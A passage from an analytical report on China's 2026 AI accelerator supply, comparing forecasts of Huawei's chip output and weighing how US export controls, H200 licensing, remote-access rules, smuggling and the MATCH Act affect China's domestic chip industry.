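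DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators from all Chinese suppliers, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei holding over half of the market. McGuire uses two scenarios for Huawei. One follows the high end of the public forecasts available in December 2025, and the other doubles that figure.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's chips | H100-equivalents |
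|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, no foreign HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
| SemiWiki, Huawei's plan | Up to 800,000 | 400,000–610,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 640,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 1.27 million |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the ratios used above, except for Epoch AI's, which is its own. The forecasts from Epoch AI and from Patel and colleagues are closer than they look in the table. Both groups think Chinese HBM is enough for roughly a quarter of a million chips, but Epoch AI also counts the 950PR and foreign memory, which Patel and colleagues exclude.

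Low forecasts have a poor record. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC later counted about 812,000 from Huawei alone. McGuire treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption. The high scenarios for 2026 are therefore worth taking seriously, but the 2025 total doesn't prove that Chinese factories did better than expected, because it depended on foreign dies and memory. Even in McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei's output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

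The most optimistic forecasts are expressed in money or market share. Wccftech reports that Bernstein expects Chinese supply of AI chips to pass domestic demand by 2028. A forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* gives the yearly figures, with supply rising from $16 billion in 2025 to $19 billion in 2026, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, when demand is forecast to be $88 billion.

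This doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's projections. At the September 2026 price of $37,300 for a 950DT, one H100-equivalent costs about $74,000, so $91 billion buys 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI had assumed, the same money buys 2.3 million. China could therefore be self-sufficient in dollar terms while producing 1% to 2% of Nvidia's compute. High prices raise the dollar value of supply, and the demand forecast reflects what Chinese buyers are likely to spend, not how much compute they would want at Nvidia's prices.

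Morgan Stanley's forecast has the same weakness. index.vn, a Vietnamese site, reports that the bank expects China to supply about 76% of its own AI chips by 2030, up from 33% in 2024. The forecast assumes 50,000 advanced wafers a month, yields of around 50% and a market of $67 billion. That market is smaller than the one Bernstein expects for 2028, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) puts domestic chips on track for nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026, but that share partly reflects uncertain deliveries of Nvidia's H200.

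Optimists and pessimists often agree on the rate of growth. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, describes CXMT's HBM as one product cycle behind the leaders and expects a 20.6-fold ramp in eleven quarters. That is about threefold a year (20.6^(4/11) ≈ 3.0), close to Epoch AI's growth rate for chips with Chinese HBM. Futurum also identifies HBM stacks as the binding constraint. It is more hopeful because it considers how soon China can catch up with a product generation, while Epoch AI considers how much compute each side will make in the meantime.

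### Can cheap electricity make up the difference?

China has an advantage in power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium Group study, rates China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy, though far behind in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Cheap, plentiful electricity makes inefficient chips easier to use, but it can't increase the number of chips.

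Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs about 2.3 times as much power as a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s to do the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic. It draws about 559 kW, compared with 145 kW for the Nvidia rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, but performs only about 1.7 times as much arithmetic.

A working data center gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, mostly from satellite images and company disclosures, that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. The computing equipment can draw 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need about 1.85 GW, compared with 0.7 GW at the GB200 rack's efficiency. The difference of a little over 1 GW is small for a country that adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year.

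The next generation of chips may not use less power. Epoch AI expects a new building at Horinger to hold about 76,000 950DTs and draw 135 MW, or 1.8 kW per chip including its share of the other computing equipment. At that rate, DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would need about 285 MW, rather than the 190 MW estimated by assuming 1.2 kW per chip.

The electricity bill is also modest. Running 170 MW all year at 8 US cents per kWh costs $119 million, less than 2% of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates Horinger cost to build. Local governments have still tried to compensate operators for their power costs. Zuhair, in *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the 'Terrible' Power Efficiency*, relays a Financial Times report that Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less efficient than Nvidia's H20 and that subsidies cut some data centers' power bills by up to half. A chip that is 50%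 less efficient needs twice as much electricity for the same work, so halving the price cancels the extra cost. Halving Horinger's bill would save about $60 million a year.

Power could be more of a limit for Nvidia's customers. At the GB200 rack's efficiency, Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents would need about 18 GW before cooling, although newer chips should need less. If a quarter of them sat idle for lack of electricity, Huawei's output would equal 5.1% of the Nvidia compute in use, up from 3.8%. About 96% of Nvidia's chips would have to sit idle for the two to be equal.

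Plentiful electricity also lets Chinese operators keep old accelerators running. An American company with a fixed power supply may have to retire an inefficient chip to make room for a better one, while a Chinese company can run both. China's stock of working compute can therefore grow even when Huawei's output doesn't, as long as the old chips last.

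## Do export controls slow the track or speed it up?

American export controls are the main reason Huawei is short of memory and SMIC has no EUV machines. They are also an important reason Chinese companies buy Huawei's chips at all. The dispute is about which effect is larger and how soon each appears.

### Two claims about the same rules

One claim is that export controls limit the quality and number of Chinese chips by withholding machines, memory and access to foundries. This has been an explicit aim of American officials since December 2024. Epoch AI's estimates support the claim. Even at the optimistic end of their confidence intervals, Huawei makes only 6% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI also doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

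The other claim is that controls give Chinese suppliers a captive market, money and practice. Its best-known advocate is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, while its Chinese rivals had gained energy and government support. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding China was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument also covers software, because developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to write for Huawei's CANN and help to improve it.

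ASML has similarly warned that a blockade on chipmaking machines would speed up Chinese toolmaking, as 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. Both companies would earn billions from the sales they defend, so their predictions need testing against other evidence.

Huawei's leaders have described both effects. Eric Xu predicted in March 2023 that sanctions would lead to the rebirth of China's chip industry. In September 2025, he said that Huawei's individual chips trail Nvidia's because sanctions prevent the company from using TSMC. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones and that it compensated with mathematics and large clusters. Ahmad and Wagner conclude much the same from their teardown, finding that controls did not stop Huawei and SMIC from shipping advanced chips but made production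 more expensive.

American policy aims to keep computing power from Chinese AI developers and to hold back the Chinese chip industry. These aims can conflict, because refusing to sell an Nvidia accelerator serves the first but may undermine the second by giving Huawei a customer.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200 in China

Nvidia could sell the weakened H20 in China without a license until April 2025, when the Trump administration began requiring one. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The administration reversed course in July and in August agreed to issue licenses in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, which it denied, and were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

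In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the far stronger H200. It matches the H100's arithmetic rate, which is twice that of Huawei's 950DT, and its 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth is a fifth higher than the 950DT's. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in January the US government began to review applications individually and charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. The government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

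Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first, although Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

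By the summer the main obstacle was getting Chinese approval. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. Each company apparently had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while Reuters reported that around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for China's approval.

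The computing power of 600,000 H200s is about two-thirds that of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and more than that of the 500,000 H100-equivalents Huawei might make that year without foreign HBM. But the 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, which would be only $4,000 per chip if it covered all 600,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of them as sales by the end of that quarter, or the figure for chips in storage is too high.

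On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. In early December the US government still allowed H200 sales case by case under its December 2025 permission, but the permission had little effect.

Congress was meanwhile moving to limit newer chips. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act is one of three chip measures in the annual defense bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the bill that week.

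### Remote access and smuggling

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, and ChinaTalk estimates that they get over a third of their compute this way. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this access. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

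Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million points of "total processing performance" to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. A chip's score is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operand. The H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A B300 scores 54,000 in 4-bit arithmetic, so the threshold is about 220 B300s, or roughly three racks of 72.

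Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies. It affects the domestic track directly by giving foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-center chip. Huawei had obtained TSMC dies through an intermediary, and the tighter checks make that harder to repeat.

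If the rule works, Chinese developers will want more of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei already sells all it can make, so at first the developers will mostly have less compute and pay higher prices.

Smuggling became a political scandal late in 2026. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had broken the rules or knowingly diverted chips, and blamed a supply chain in which chips may be resold more than once before they reach the final buyer.

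Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, after which Nvidia stopped selling to it. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. A Justice Department indictment made public five days later alleges that an executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China.

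The Senate committee is also examining the government's role and has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Its chairman, Tim Scott, named smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access as the main loopholes (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

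Stopping smuggled Nvidia servers sends buyers to Huawei, whose Ascend systems compete with them, but stopping smuggled HBM deprives Huawei of an Ascend part it can't easily replace. Officials who want to slow the domestic track would therefore gain more from policing memory, though the hearing was mostly about servers.

### The dispute over older ASML machines

The defense bill's most important measure for Chinese factories is the MATCH Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced in April 2026. Dutch rules already restrict ASML's most advanced machines. The act would extend the restrictions to older DUV machines and ban both sales and servicing, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The act asks allies to adopt matching rules. If they refuse, the United States could impose its own controls on their companies' products,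 including spare parts for machines already in China, 快科技 reports.

The Dutch government opposes the act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, and parliament has backed him. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argues that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The act could also affect the Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

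China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. The research firm Morningstar put the sales at risk at €5 billion to €7 billion but thought ASML could make most of those sales elsewhere. The financial objection is therefore weaker than it looks, though the Dutch argument about who decides on Dutch exports doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

On December 9, it was still unclear whether the act would become law. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called it too broad and suggested that it might slip to 2027. But AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists it in the defense bill text released on December 8. Neither chamber had yet passed that bill, and the Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to lobby against the act.

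### China's case for self-reliance

The Chinese case for domestic chips is that a supply another government can stop isn't secure, so the chips don't have to be as good as Nvidia's. Huawei lost access to TSMC within months in 2020. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, then permitted the H200, which Nvidia itself stopped shipping less than a year later. A company planning a data center to run for five years can't rely on such a supplier.

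Chinese regulators also argue that imported chips could be a security risk. The third measure in the defense bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location, at least as introduced. That would help against smuggling, but it would also strengthen the Chinese argument that a foreign government could monitor the hardware. When Congress moved in July to attach the three measures to the bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

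Another argument is that the parts of a chip industry develop together. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology institute, told the state newspaper Global Times that chip design, equipment, packaging, components and materials were all expanding at once. He expects China to keep replacing foreign products with domestic ones whether Washington tightens or eases its controls, Ma reports. The toolmaker SMEE says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines and were available over 92% of the time. This experience is valuable, but these are dry lithography machines, which can't print the finest layers of N+3.

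Ma also cites a 111% rise in the value of China's chip exports, to $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026. This is weaker evidence, because memory prices had risen several-fold and the total includes chips that foreign companies make in China.

Chinese AI developers could use the H200s waiting in Hong Kong now, but Beijing is limiting imports. Georgetown University's Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, Technopolis News reports. Like American export controls, the import limits leave developers with less compute today and reserve customers for domestic suppliers.

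### Did the effort begin before the controls?

China's effort to make its own chips began before the controls. The national chip fund started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and CXMT was founded in 2016. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the US added it to the Entity List.

The fund's second phase in 2019 had 204 billion yuan, 47% more than the first, and the third phase in 2024 had 344 billion, 69% more than the second. Faster growth after the controls fits the view that the controls stimulated spending. But advanced factories were also becoming more expensive, and the government might have raised its spending anyway.

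The change in SMIC's customers is better evidence. Huawei accounted for 14% of TSMC's sales in 2019, or about $4.8 billion, which was more than SMIC's entire revenue of $3.1 billion that year. The state could pay SMIC to develop advanced processes, but it could hardly persuade Huawei to use them while TSMC offered better ones. The 2020 rules stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei, so SMIC gained a demanding customer with excellent engineers and a strong reason to tolerate poor yields.

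The quality of Huawei's chips suggests that the controls have slowed China's progress. Six years after losing access to TSMC's N5 process, Huawei was still using a less dense one, SMIC's N+3. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still be using TSMC's best processes, and SMIC might have several years' experience with EUV.

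SMIC does not appear to have gained much on TSMC either. It was shipping its first 7 nm-class chips by mid-2022, at most four years after TSMC began volume production of N7. It matched the density of TSMC's N6 in late 2025, five years after N6 entered volume production. The comparison is loose because SMIC's first 7 nm-class process was less dense than N7, but Huawei's orders have not visibly shortened the lag.

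### Did buyers abandon Ascend when they could get Nvidia?

If Huang is right, legal sales of Nvidia chips should take customers from Huawei. This has sometimes happened with training. DeepSeek, for example, returned to Nvidia after its training run on Ascends failed. But total demand for Ascends can stay high even when Nvidia can sell to China. In September 2024, when Nvidia could freely sell the H20, Reuters reported that ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910Bs that year but had received fewer than 30,000 by July.

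The H200 episode looks similar. Deliveries began in August 2026, yet Huawei raised its 950DT prices between July and September. In both periods, Huawei seems to have had few chips it couldn't sell.

These are imperfect tests. The H20 was a weak product, and China admitted too few H200s to satisfy demand. If all 600,000 had entered at once, some buyers might have canceled their Ascend orders. Still, the episode shows a problem with Huang's remedy. Even if export controls created Huawei's captive market, lifting them doesn't by itself end it, because Beijing can limit or block imports of American chips.

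### Which inputs stayed scarce?

| Input | Foreign supply to China | Chinese replacement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Never available | Prototype without working chips |
| HBM | Restricted since December 2024 | Small quantities at low yield |
| Advanced foundry services | Closed to Huawei since 2020 | SMIC, at about half the density of TSMC's N3P |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Older models available | First machines under test |
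| Etching and deposition machines | Partly restricted | Strong sales, but weaker at the hardest steps |
| Phone memory (LPDDR) | Available | CXMT in large volume |

The inputs under the tightest controls are also the ones China is shortest of, as we would expect if controls slow the track. But Washington chose those inputs partly because they are hard to make, so some of the scarcity would exist without controls. The controls have most clearly worked on EUV machines and HBM, where China has spent heavily and still has little to use.

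Substitution can happen without a ban, as it has with LPDDR memory. Ahmad and Wagner found current Samsung memory in Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, and the larger versions they obtained contained either Samsung or CXMT memory. CXMT's chips are about as dense as those from a process one generation older than Samsung's. CXMT became a large supplier while Samsung was still selling to Huawei. Chinese companies are likely to replace inputs like this with or without controls. In HBM, Chinese memory makers have a captive market, but it has not yet made up for their lack of experience and equipment.

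ASML's argument fits immersion scanners better. Foundries that could buy a proven machine had little reason to risk wafers on a Chinese one, and Chinese scanners are only now entering trial production. But the EUV prototype shows that denying China a machine doesn't quickly create a competitor either.

### How both claims can be true

Denial takes effect at once, while the benefits of a protected market take years to build up. A made-up example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose an industry without controls would produce 100 units of compute in the first year and grow by 40% a year. Controls cut the first year's output to 25 but raise growth to 80%:

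- year 1: 25 instead of 100
- year 4: 146 instead of 274
- year 7: 850 instead of 753

Yearly output under controls exceeds yearly output without them in the seventh year, but total output doesn't catch up until about the ninth. If growth is 60% instead of 80%, yearly output doesn't pull ahead until the twelfth year.

So an analyst looking at 2028 will care about missing HBM, while one looking at 2035 will care about whether Chinese engineers have learned to make it, and the two can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. The example also depends on controls raising growth for many years. Nobody has demonstrated that they do, and a company that learns quickly from a captive market can still stall because it lacks a machine.

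### Selling chips, machines or memory

Selling finished accelerators has the quickest effect on Chinese AI developers and the smallest on Chinese factories. Each H200 adds one H100-equivalent of computing power as soon as it is running, but it eventually wears out. SMIC and CXMT learn nothing from it, and its users stay on CUDA. Huawei loses revenue only if it could have supplied a chip instead, which it often can't during a shortage.

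A lithography machine can work for decades. On the earlier assumption that one scanner supports 3,300 advanced wafers a month and each wafer supplies 20 Ascend 950s, the potential output is:

3,300 × 20 × 12 × 0.505 ≈ 400,000 H100-equivalents a year

A shortage of memory limits Huawei's chip output in 2026, so an extra scanner would do little to raise it immediately. It could matter a great deal later in the decade, when logic may become the bottleneck again. But every scanner ASML sells also takes an order from a Chinese toolmaker. A sales ban would therefore limit SMIC's expansion for years while helping its future suppliers. A servicing ban would hurt SMIC sooner, because its existing scanners would gradually lose speed and accuracy.

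Foreign memory would raise Huawei's output fastest. A million 24 GB stacks of suitable HBM would supply 200,000 finished 950DTs after packaging losses, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That would nearly double what Huawei can build with Chinese HBM in 2026. CXMT would lose some of its captive market and might then put less effort into HBM, since ordinary DRAM is so profitable.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can have different effects depending on whether it reaches China inside an H200 or is sold separately. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM and provides one H100-equivalent of compute. If Huawei bought six stacks for its own chips, they would provide about 0.6 H100-equivalents (6 ÷ 4 × 0.80 × 0.505). Chinese developers would get less compute this way, but Huawei would earn the revenue, SMIC would make the logic dies, and more software would run on CANN. A government that accepts China having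 some compute but doesn't want to strengthen its chip industry should therefore be more willing to license H200s than HBM.
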